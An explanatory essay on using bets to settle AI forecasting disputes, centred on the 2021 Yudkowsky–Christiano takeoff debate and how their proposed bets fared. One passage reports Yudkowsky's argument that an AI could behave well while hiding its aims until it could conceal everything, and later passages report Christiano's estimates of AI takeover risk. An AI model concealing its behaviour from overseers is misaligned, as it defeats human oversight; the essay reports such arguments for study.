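# Turning disagreements among AI researchers into bets on observable outcomes

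## What two people need before they can bet

AI researchers disagree about how fast the technology will improve and whether it will end in catastrophe. They mostly argue in essays and on forums, and an argument can run for years without either side changing its mind. Some have instead looked for an event that one person thinks is more likely than the other does, agreed in advance how to judge it, and put money or reputation on the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent researchers on the risks of advanced AI, made the best-documented attempt in 2021. Others have bet on how well AI systems will do on tests, and a few on whether humanity will survive.

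Scientists were betting on their disputes long before AI existed. The method is simple and starts with a price.

### The room between two probabilities

Suppose Ann gives an event a 60% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and a contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Ann values the contract at 60 cents on average, so she expects to gain if she buys it for less. Ben values it at 30 cents, so he expects to gain if he sells it for more. Any price between 30 and 60 cents therefore looks favourable to both (Aldous and Bruss, 2023, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*).

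If they trade 100 contracts at the midpoint price of 45 cents each, Ann puts up $45, Ben puts up $55, and the winner takes the $100.

- Ann expects 0.60 × $55 − 0.40 × $45 = $15.
- Ben expects 0.70 × $45 − 0.30 × $55 = $15.

Both calculated correctly but used different probabilities, and since one person's gain is the other's loss, they cannot both be right to expect a profit. In general, a buyer with probability p who pays price r expects to gain p − r per contract, and a seller with the lower probability q expects to gain r − q. These expected gains add up to p − q at any price, so changing the price only moves expected profit from one person to the other.

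Bettors often quote odds, the ratio of the two stakes, instead of a price. Here the odds are 55 to 45 against the event. The ratio determines the probability at which the bet is fair, so a price of 20 cents is the same offer as odds of 4 to 1 against.

Aldous and Bruss assume that both people's estimates scatter evenly around the true probability, and that people buy more contracts when they see a bigger advantage. At the midpoint price, Ann's average gain is then proportional to the variance of Ben's errors minus the variance of her own. The more accurate forecaster therefore wins on average, but it may take many bets for this to show.

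The midpoint rule also rewards lying. If Ann says 40% when she believes 60%, the price drops to 35 cents and her expected gain per contract rises from 15 cents to 25. *Even Odds*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, remedies this by letting the announced probabilities set the size of the bet as well as its price. If Ann puts the probability that the event will happen at p, Ben puts the probability that it won't at q, and neither will risk more than d dollars, then Ann stakes d(p² − (1−q)²) and Ben stakes d(q² − (1−p)²). With a $25 limit, Ann stakes $6.75 and Ben $8.25. The price is still 45 cents on the dollar, and each expects to gain $2.25. If Ann pretends to believe 40%, she still gets the lower price, but the stakes shrink to $1.75 and $3.25 and her expected gain falls to $1.25. The rule makes honesty more profitable than lying, but it keeps bets small. One commenter who introduced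 it in a betting thread reported that two prominent users stopped using it because of the small bets.

Custom can also prevent bets. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib about people who insist on even odds, which usually means no bet happens. If Ann is 99% sure an event will happen and Ben is 80% sure, neither would want to bet against it at even odds. Both would accept odds of 5 to 1, which is about 83 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens.

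All this assumes that people have one exact probability to trade on. Philosophers have long defined your degree of belief in an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that there may be no such price. Someone with a vague opinion may buy only at a price well below the one at which they would sell. If Ann says 60% but will pay at most 40 cents, and Ben says 30% but wants at least 50 cents, they can't agree on a bet even though their estimates differ by 30 points.

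### What the terms have to contain

Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, gives about the smallest complete example. John bets Mary $5 at even odds that it will rain next Monday. They put the bet in writing, and because they don't entirely trust each other, each gives $5 to Frank, who will hand over the $10 on Tuesday. Beyond a price, such a bet needs:

- An event that an outsider can check. *Operationalisation* is the replacement of a vague claim by an event of this kind. Hanson wants the wording to be "both relevant to some important issue and minimally ambiguous", and suggests notes on the intended meaning of words and the criteria for judging.
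- A date. Without one, whoever expects the event can always say that it is still coming.
- Someone to decide. *Resolution* is the decision, under terms fixed beforehand, about whether the event happened. Frank can look out of the window. A harder question may need a paid judge with no stake in the answer, and Hanson would let the judge rule that a question is too vague to call.
- A stake worth collecting. People may not bother with trifles, and the prize must still have value in the world where you win it. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.
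- A link between the event and the dispute behind it.

Even with all of these in place, a person can sensibly decline. Hanson's advice about a stranger who offers a bet on an odd subject is to walk away, because the offer is itself evidence that the stranger knows something. (Economists have a "no-trade theorem" that takes this worry to its limit, where ideally rational people with the same starting assumptions never bet against each other at all.)

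A date, a judge and a checkable event make a bet workable, but the outcome bears on the dispute only to the extent that one theory makes the event more likely than the other does. Suppose John and Mary disagree about whether the climate is getting wetter, and they bet $10 on whether it will rain on Monday. Monday's weather will determine who gets the $10, but it won't help resolve their argument about the climate. Their theories may not even be the reason they disagreed about Monday, since John might have just seen a forecast.

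These requirements can also conflict. Hanson recommends questions close to direct observation because people can judge them. But the questions that start arguments are often large and slow to resolve, and he concedes that some take decades or centuries. Anyone who wants a bet that pays out soon has to bet on something measurable rather than on the theory itself, and the outcome may no longer bear on the theory.

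### Metal prices, 1980 to 1990

A famous scientific wager shows how much a well-drafted contract can leave unresolved. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, expected population growth to make raw materials scarce and expensive. The economist Julian Simon expected people to respond to high prices by using less, finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, which would push prices lower than before. Simon let Ehrlich pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away.

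Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each at 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. A clause in the contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the closing date. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

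Nobody disputed who had won, but there was disagreement about what the win meant. A few months later, the environmental writer Donella Meadows (1991) reported Ehrlich as saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything". He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, and said he worried more about the planet's capacity to absorb human impacts. Meadows also reported the argument that he had bet on the wrong indicator. Cartels, governments and speculators all influence metal prices, and a physical measure such as the grade of ore that miners dig up would have tracked depletion better. Ore grades were closer to the subject of the dispute, but Meadows added that such figures were not readily available, while prices were easy to check.

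In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) replayed the wager with the same five metals over 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. Simon's bet happened to fall in one of the fifteen worst decades for holding those metals. *Better lucky than good* (2022), which analyses the wager as an investment, also concludes that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses his basket carefully.

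HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* disputes the count by pricing the metals in hours of blue-collar work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars. On that basis, Simon wins 54.2% of ten-year periods from 1900 to 2019. Both counts are less precise than their decimals suggest because the periods overlap. The periods 1980 to 1990 and 1981 to 1991, for example, share nine years, and a little over a century contains only about eleven separate decades.

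In HumanProgress' figures, the basket became 87.2% cheaper in working hours over the whole period, which strongly supports Simon's view of the long run. But by the same measure, he would have had little better than an even chance of winning a bet on a random decade. Someone can be right about a long-run trend and still lose a ten-year bet on it. According to Econlib's *A longer term Simon Ehrlich bet*, Simon knew this and always admitted that he could lose.

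A climate wager from the same year had the opposite outcome and changed just as little. James Hansen of NASA bet the climatologist Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures. Ellsaesser lost within six months but kept his opinion. "I think he lucked out", he told people, which was not unreasonable given only one warm year.

Simon and Ehrlich never made a second bet. Both were willing, but each would bet only on his own idea of what the argument was about. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed fifteen trends, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and cropland per person. Simon declined because he cared about human welfare and did not accept that these trends measured it. He compared their offer to answering a forecast of better athletic performances with a bet on the condition of the track.

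### Why bet at all

Hanson argues for betting because academic life rewards people for being popular and telling a good story, and does little for someone who turns out years later to have been right. People who bet on a claim when they make it stand to lose money if they are wrong, whether or not losing changes their minds. He found a precedent from around 1651, when medical outsiders challenged the established physicians to divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals, for a wager of 300 florins. To make the bet fair, the challengers had to design something close to a modern clinical trial.

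Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift drew ridicule after 1915 and became standard in the 1960s. Wegener could have offered a small bet at 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to leave that figure unchallenged or bet money against it. Hanson thinks they could no longer have dismissed the theory with just silence and mockery.

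In 2012, the forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet one of his critics on the US presidential election. His odds were then between 3 and 4 to 1 for Obama. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, objected that the offer made him look partisan. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that a forecaster who believes his own odds should be willing to take either side at those odds, even if a coin flip chose the side.

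The "tax" falls on people who exaggerate. Someone who announces 80% while believing 60% has offered to pay 80 cents for a contract he thinks is worth 60, so he expects to lose 20 cents on each one a critic sells him. An honest forecaster expects to lose nothing. The tax works only if the critic chooses who buys and who sells. Tabarrok's coin shows that a forecaster has no interest in who wins, but it also removes the tax, because the exaggerator is as likely to sell at the inflated price as to buy at it, and on average he loses nothing by exaggerating.

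Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, feared that an obligation to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan replied on Econlib that it would tax only those who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson similarly distinguishes offering an interesting idea from insisting that everyone else agree. That distinction seems right as a matter of manners, but it doesn't address people who sincerely hold a view and cannot find a good event to bet on. Many people in the history of AI wagers have had this problem.

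### Bets, markets and forecasts

Hanson wanted a market, with many people trading the same contract. When a contract that pays $10 if it rains trades at $3.20, the traders have jointly put the chance of rain at 32%. Holders can sell whenever they like, so a question that takes decades to settle need not tie up anyone's money that long. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015) reports that economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later built such a market, where traders bet on which psychology papers would fail to replicate.

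Hanson calls a bet between two people "a very thin market", and an onlooker learns much less from its price than from a thicker market's. If Ann and Ben bet at 45 cents, the onlooker learns that one of them has an estimate above that figure and the other below it, but not how far. However, both opponents are named and have accepted the wording, which makes it harder for the loser to object to the test afterwards.

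A person can publish a probability without anyone else agreeing to the terms, and others can score it once the outcome is known. This makes it easy to forecast almost anything, but a forecaster who is wrong loses only reputation. Hanson considered running a game for "bragging rights" and worried that without money the incentives would be suspect. Forecasts do record each person's probability, which a bet can hide. If Ann and Ben both publish forecasts and the event happens, everyone can see that she gave it twice the probability he did, which forecasters call one bit of evidence in her favour.

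## Fast or slow takeoff: the 2021 dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Yudkowsky and Christiano both think people could lose control of AI by the end of it. In 2021 they disagreed about the years just before that. Christiano expected a *slow takeoff*, in which AI transforms the economy step by step before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected a *fast takeoff*, in which the decisive jump in AI power can come with little economic change beforehand.

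The answer matters for planning. If Christiano is right, weaker AI will have transformed the world before the most dangerous systems arrive, but if Yudkowsky is right, the world may look fairly ordinary until shortly before then.

### Christiano's doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that slow takeoff is more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, with economic growth and military power almost as great as its successor's.

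He turned this into a test based on gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if GWP doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. (The four years have to end first because any one-year doubling also falls within a four-year period of doubling.) He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

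In 2021 Christiano put world growth at 3–4% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about 18 to 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. He thought AI would be powerful enough to produce growth of, say, 50% a year before it could produce 100%, and that getting from one to the other would probably take years rather than months or decades.

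"Slow" is slightly misleading, because Christiano's slow takeoff also ends in an explosion, though people would see a good deal of acceleration first. Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might then take only six months, and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of doublings fits into 24 months.

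Christiano's other main claim was that heavily funded fields improve in small steps. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, years before many people expected it. Christiano thought such leaps happen when a large laboratory enters a field previously led by individual programmers, where easy gains remain. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021 and expected this to reach trillions. By then competitors would have taken the easy gains. If some AI could go from human level to world-ending power in a day, he argued, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached that power first.

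Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern he described. He wasn't certain of his conclusion, and in another online discussion he gave slow takeoff a 70% probability and fast takeoff 30%.

### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling. He mainly expected that growth would stay at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

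In Yudkowsky's scenario, growth stays near its trend because regulation, rather than technology, holds the economy back. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it. Laws restrict house-building and migration, and they would also restrict AI systems that built houses. A company with world-ending technology could use it to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before the car was due for approval.

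He agreed with Christiano that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he did not accept that it would have nearly as much impact. People can always look back and find a predecessor, he argued, and it often did almost nothing. He gave these examples:

- The first nuclear pile went critical in a squash court in Chicago. An hour earlier it had been almost critical, and it gave very little power.
- The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.
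- Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery, but nothing like a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

Yudkowsky also used the pile to answer Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. If each neutron in a pile leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of what it was after 10,000 generations. In a pile of almost identical design where each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones, the number grows about 22,000-fold over as many generations. Yudkowsky accepted that a mediocre self-improver would exist, but thought it might exist for only a month, or an hour.

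Both men thought the chimpanzee example was important. Christiano called it the best argument for fast takeoff but still a weak one. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful or for doing science, he argued, so their uselessness shows little about what engineers will get when they aim for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't matter what evolution had selected for. In his view, a few genetic changes turned an animal that could handle a chimpanzee's problems into one that could build spaceships, so a small change in design can bring a huge gain in generality. The example shows that such a change exists, but not that AI developers will find it before they find something less general that makes a great deal of money. Yudkowsky allowed that current methods might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

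Yudkowsky had two further reasons to expect jumps. First, an AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its skill at concealment improved gradually. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well until it could hide everything, and then to act. Second, he doubted that investors would find the right projects in time. They could put a trillion dollars into AI while a small team working separately built the decisive prototype. The Wright Flyer cost little compared with all research on vehicles, as did the first atomic pile compared with all military research.

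### The evening of 14 September

The two men argued directly because Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky spent several hours typing blunt comments on it, section by section, into a group chat. He compared the essay to the arguments that Robin Hanson, the economist who wanted scientists to bet, had made in their 2008 debate about sudden jumps in AI. Yudkowsky wrote that people who found such arguments convincing were the sort whom AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 had "caught flatfooted".

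Christiano joined the discussion and said that, to the extent that anyone could derive predictions about 2015–2020 from Yudkowsky's views, those predictions had been much more wrong than right. He offered bets about 2025, mainly to make it clearer in hindsight whether Yudkowsky had been right. Yudkowsky replied that, on the scale from Hanson's position to his own, events had gone past his end, and he counted that as his own error.

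He then asked Christiano for ten-year predictions. Christiano expected AI in any field to become gradually more useful, eventually pass human output, and then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to speed up programming a lot before anything worse happened.

Yudkowsky said his own confident claims concerned a later stage, "after it starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides". He was comparing AI to a rocket, whose path is hard to predict at low altitude and easier to predict higher up. Christiano found this hard to square with the earlier comments. He thought Yudkowsky had to be making some kind of prediction himself if he wanted to say that developments kept surprising people.

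Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet until after midnight, considering measures including income from coding assistants and Nvidia's share price, but did not agree on one that night.

### Why two opposed views gave so few different forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano had little to bet on because they gave nearly the same probabilities for the next few years. Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". In Christiano's story, smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Both men forecast the near future by extending existing trends, which they knew was a good method.

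Christiano had assumed that anyone who thought the world could end suddenly must also expect some products to jump from no value to $100 billion a year. But Yudkowsky thought bureaucracy would delay such products without delaying the end of the world. Christiano said this was the main thing he had learned from the conversation. It ruled out many of the easiest bets, because money was his only general measure of whether a technology was a big deal.

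Where their forecasts did differ, Yudkowsky's usually just covered a wider range of outcomes. Christiano suggested that income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, might quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two.

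For example, suppose one forecaster thinks a quantity has an 80% chance of staying within a certain range, and another thinks it has a 50% chance.

- If it stays in the range, the result favours the first forecaster by 80 to 50, a ratio of 1.6.
- If it leaves the range, the result favours the second by 50 to 20, a ratio of 2.5.

A single uneventful year is only weak evidence against the wide view, but ten independent results inside the range would favour the narrow view by about 110 to 1. Someone can calculate these odds only if the person with the wide view has written down the 50%, and Yudkowsky had mostly not given numbers.

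Yudkowsky suggested a bet in which Christiano would name a path for Codex and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else but that". Christiano declined, because he was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed to make money. Only a big jump in income would surprise one of them more than the other, so the bet had to be about whether income went over or under some figure.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended the world, if it ever did. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard, but agreed that growth on this scale, if clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of what Christiano had predicted. Christiano would win a bet on this as soon as the growth came, but Yudkowsky would win only when the world ended without it, because growth that didn't come one year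 could still come the next. "But you don't get to win until doom," Christiano told him. Yudkowsky saw a tiny value in hearing Christiano admit six months before the end that Yudkowsky was right, and Christiano said that he personally cared a lot about those six months.

Setting a deadline would have changed the subject of the bet from takeoff to *timelines*, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. If they had bet on 10% growth by 2030, Christiano could have lost simply because AI of every kind arrived later than that. People can agree on the date and disagree about the takeoff, or the other way round.

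The two also cared about different quantities. When Christiano asked whether one could measure how fast AI researchers were making progress, Yudkowsky answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking the fall in computing power needed for a given task, or the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool" to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. He found it alien to care about gross domestic product (GDP), and later said he had never tried to become an expert on things like how much money was invested in Intel. Other forecasters have also objected to using GDP as the measure, because AI could take events past a point of no return before economic growth speeds up at all.

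The same difference came up in the comments after the exchange appeared online in November 2021. One reader posted a graph of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, in which GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend. Another replied that this missed why GPT-3 had mattered, because nobody had worked out from the graph what a model with that perplexity would be able to do. Yudkowsky agreed. He argued that a smooth trend is little use for predicting abilities unless someone knows where on the line they appear, and that there is no earlier case of AI development from which to learn this.

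Christiano said he was willing to forecast the jobs AI would do, the money people would pay for it, or its score on any existing benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). He invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures if these were the wrong ones. The request was fair but hard to meet, because the milestones that impress people are often difficult to define even after they are reached, let alone in advance. The two men eventually found one clearly defined milestone, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and both gave probabilities for it.

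### Who may claim credit

Christiano could accept that the real disagreement might have no consequences anyone could check in advance. In that case, he thought Yudkowsky should not "claim credit for the worldview making great predictions" or treat developments as a failure of the opposing view. If the two views implied the same events over the next five years, Yudkowsky should not, in his view, say in 2026 that the world had turned out as he described.

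Christiano included himself among the people who needed to make bets in advance. He said he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a machine-learning paper with a surprisingly large effect or a laboratory failing to invest in an obvious opportunity, but he saw more evidence for the other side. Such bets would correct for hindsight and for his inability to work out what Yudkowsky's view implied about a given event.

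Yudkowsky answered that Christiano could publish his own view of the next five years without him. It would be better if they disagreed on part of it, but Christiano would earn credit for being right either way. Yudkowsky said Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had earned credit like this by predicting that he could master Go, and Dario Amodei by predicting that larger models of the same kind would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought it wasn't enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him, and that he should have said publicly beforehand that he expected it.

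Christiano replied that publishing a forecast alone wouldn't tell him whether he should pay more attention to Yudkowsky. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks a certain kind of surprise has a 20% chance of happening in each of five cases, and Christiano thinks 5%. If the cases are independent, the chance of no surprises is about 33% on Yudkowsky's figures and 77% on Christiano's. No surprises would therefore favour Christiano by about 2.4 to 1, a little over one bit of evidence. Exactly one surprise would favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. But if Christiano publishes only his own 5%, and two surprises happen in 20 cases, he learns only that his figure was perhaps a bit low.

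Each had a point. Yudkowsky was right that Christiano could start building a reputation on his own. But Yudkowsky's remark about people being caught out compared his own understanding with theirs, so he needed forecasts from both sides to support it, and his own were largely missing. Readers disagreed about whether his past successes amounted to a track record. One insisted that only scored probabilities count, and another replied that anyone who ignores unscored successes should ignore unscored mistakes too.

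Christiano also claimed that his view of advanced AI came from the same understanding he used for near-term questions, so people should trust it less if he did badly on those. He pointed out that Yudkowsky was not offering his own view to be tested in this way. If Yudkowsky's claims really concern only the last stage, losing a series of bets on company revenues would barely count against them.

Christiano thought evidence could still count against the view. Yudkowsky expected weak AI systems to have little effect on the world, so large enough effects from weak AI should count against him, though it was hard to tell how large. In another discussion, Christiano suggested that all of the evidence might come as AI went from $1 trillion of impact to $10 trillion, because Yudkowsky thought that step improbable. Christiano said that without a stated forecast he was in a sense "not allowed" to update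 on what happened, but that he would do so anyway.

### What they have said since

The next day Yudkowsky conceded that he could imagine very powerful AI coming from many companies each adding small improvements in a direction everyone already knew, roughly as the chip industry has worked. He objected to treating this as the default, arguing that important inventions more often come from areas where few people are investing. He also thought everyone would die in that world too, so the speed of takeoff mattered less to him than it did to Christiano. In November he mentioned that he was writing a scenario for the next five years in which the world starts to end in 2025. He presented it only as something his view did not rule out, so the fact that it didn't happen is weak evidence against him.

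Christiano has recently become much more alarmed about the near future. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published in September, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk over one year and 15% over three that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. He thought full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. That automation might set off "a rapid intelligence explosion", with more progress in algorithms in six months than in the near-decade since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He called the evidence for this very uncertain.

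In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported for Forbes Australia that he told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions, and people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. His September estimate of 15% was far lower, but it allowed for the chance that developers or governments would slow down.

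A few days later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

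None of these statements is a concession to Yudkowsky on takeoff speed. A takeover is about who is in control, and could follow either a slow or a fast takeoff. In 2021, Christiano already expected AI research to speed itself up, and described doublings in 12, 6 and 3 months. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he told the Toronto audience much the same about AI progress.

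His new dates fit poorly with his old test. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would count as fast by the 2018 definition. Superintelligence might also take longer to affect world output, which would leave time for a four-year doubling. Christiano had not ruled out a fast takeoff, though, and had given it a 30% chance. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked him what he would think if all hell broke loose as early as 2025. Christiano answered that his prediction would have been wrong if this meant something on the scale of a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy, but not if it only meant that things felt crazy.

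## The bets proposed in 2021 and dropped, and what has happened since

Yudkowsky and Christiano kept looking for a bet for ten days after their conversation of 14 September 2021. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined them and suggested some bets. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the first conversation, and Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published the next ones. They named many measurable events, some of which have since happened. But they never settled terms except for the olympiad forecasts, so anyone who scores the other proposals now is judging in hindsight, and Yudkowsky or Christiano could fairly reject the result.

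### Income from coding assistants

Christiano had guessed that Codex would earn less than $10 million a year at first and that its income would then double every year. Yudkowsky suggested a bet that Christiano would win if the income followed a smooth exponential curve and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. He asked how they would quantify the difference, and they didn't find a way.

Both also saw that the measure might be unfair to Yudkowsky. Christiano pointed out that programmers might adopt a tool slowly even if its abilities improved suddenly. Yudkowsky added that competing sellers might earn much less than their tools were worth, and that better technology might not change this.

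Christiano's guess was far too low. If income had started at $10 million in 2022, the highest starting figure he allowed, yearly doubling would have brought it to $20 million in 2023 and $80 million in 2025. In October 2023 Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot, an assistant first built on Codex, had more than a million paying users. The cheapest plan cost $100 a year, which implies an annual income of roughly $100 million. In late 2025 Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, each reported that its coding product was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. The combined rate is about 25 times the $80 million that Christiano's guess allowed for all of 2025.

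Yudkowsky would therefore have won an over/under bet on the amount. Christiano had said a big jump in value was the one outcome that would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, and Cursor's income grew about tenfold during 2025.

But events came in the order Christiano had described. Mediocre assistants earned modest sums first, then better ones earned more, both well before any catastrophe. The result counts more against the growth rate he predicted than against his theory. Yudkowsky also deserves little credit for it, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either stagnation or a massive leap.

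### Nvidia's lead

Christiano said in the first conversation that Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, was charging a tenfold markup on its graphics processors because it was so far ahead of its rivals. He expected competitors such as Google to erode that markup. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI, though they might still do well in a general AI boom.

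He had already put money on this and lost, because over the previous year his holdings in other semiconductor companies had risen 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said this made him like the bet more for the following year.

Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, so there was nobody to bet against. He also thought a comparison between two companies would be noisy. Christiano had offered to compare Nvidia with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could have decided that bet for reasons unrelated to AI. They also did not set a date.

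The winner would have depended on the length of the bet. Christiano would have narrowly won over one year, since Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 40% by September 2022 and TSMC's by about a third, but he would have lost badly over four. Nvidia's value rose ninefold, from about $550 billion in September 2021 to $5 trillion in October 2025, when it became the first company worth that much. TSMC's value went up about two and a half times.

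The markup grew too. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, Nvidia kept 65 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of its products. Three years later it kept 75 cents. On average, its prices had gone from just under three times those costs to four times. (These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so they are not directly comparable with Christiano's tenfold estimate.)

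This has some bearing on takeoff because Christiano's argument depends partly on competition making it hard for anyone to get far ahead in a field where others are spending heavily. Yudkowsky remarked at the time that a tenfold markup sounded unlike the world Christiano was describing, and Nvidia kept its lead as spending on AI soared. But Christiano had invited him to make a counter-prediction and told him he couldn't claim afterwards to have been right if he didn't. Yudkowsky made none, so by that rule he gets no credit, even though the stock market turned out to be more accurate than Christiano.

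### World growth of 10% in a year

They dropped this bet because Yudkowsky, who doubted that such growth would come, could collect only when the world ended.

They had discussed excluding a rebound from the pandemic, because Yudkowsky did not want to lose the bet that way. His worry was reasonable. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020 and then grew by a little over 6% in 2021, with no real help from AI. By the International Monetary Fund's figures, growth was back to a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, within the range Christiano gave as normal in 2021. The question is still open, and ordinary growth so far doesn't favour either man, since both expected it for the time being.

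Yudkowsky wanted something that would settle the matter sooner, so he asked Christiano for the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled over four years. At first Christiano ruled out only things that would themselves have caused the doubling. Yudkowsky found this answer too safe to be useful because it followed directly from the theory.

Pressed further, Christiano said there were lots of things he didn't expect before the doubling. He named two:

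- prototypes of factories that could build other factories in less than two years
- automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input

The first has not happened, but the second arguably has. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its system had come up with a hypothesis, run the experiments and written a machine-learning paper that reviewers scored highly enough for a conference workshop. AI agents have become far more capable since then, and there has been no four-year doubling.

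This is probably Christiano's clearest failed prediction in these conversations. He was speaking off the cuff, and he might reply that he meant a full replacement for a human researcher. Yudkowsky expected AI to be "still pretty partial" as the end approached, so he did not predict the opposite. Christiano's remark would still have made a good bet, because he could have lost it long before any catastrophe.

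### Training runs of $50 billion and $10 trillion

For this proposal, Yudkowsky and Christiano hid their numbers behind spoiler tags so that neither would influence the other. Yudkowsky wrote that once spending on a single AI megaproject passed $50 billion, an onlooker should start to lean slightly toward Christiano's view. At $10 trillion, the evidence would be much stronger. He guessed that such spending was perhaps 20 times more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, which would make it a little over four bits of evidence.

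Christiano's example was Google investing $100 billion to train one model. After seeing Yudkowsky's figure, he also gave one of about $10 trillion, but for the whole effort to build transformative AI, including research, chip manufacturing and data centres. Yudkowsky later spoke of $10 trillion "to train a model", which is a very different use of the same number.

The proposed bet had no deadline, and only Christiano could win it, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Yudkowsky had named events that would count against his own view, and he thought Christiano owed him a little for this and should now name some events that would make Christiano worry that Yudkowsky was right.

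No known training run has cost close to $50 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the most expensive runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. But a "megaproject" can be much larger than a single training run. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, which would train and run many models.

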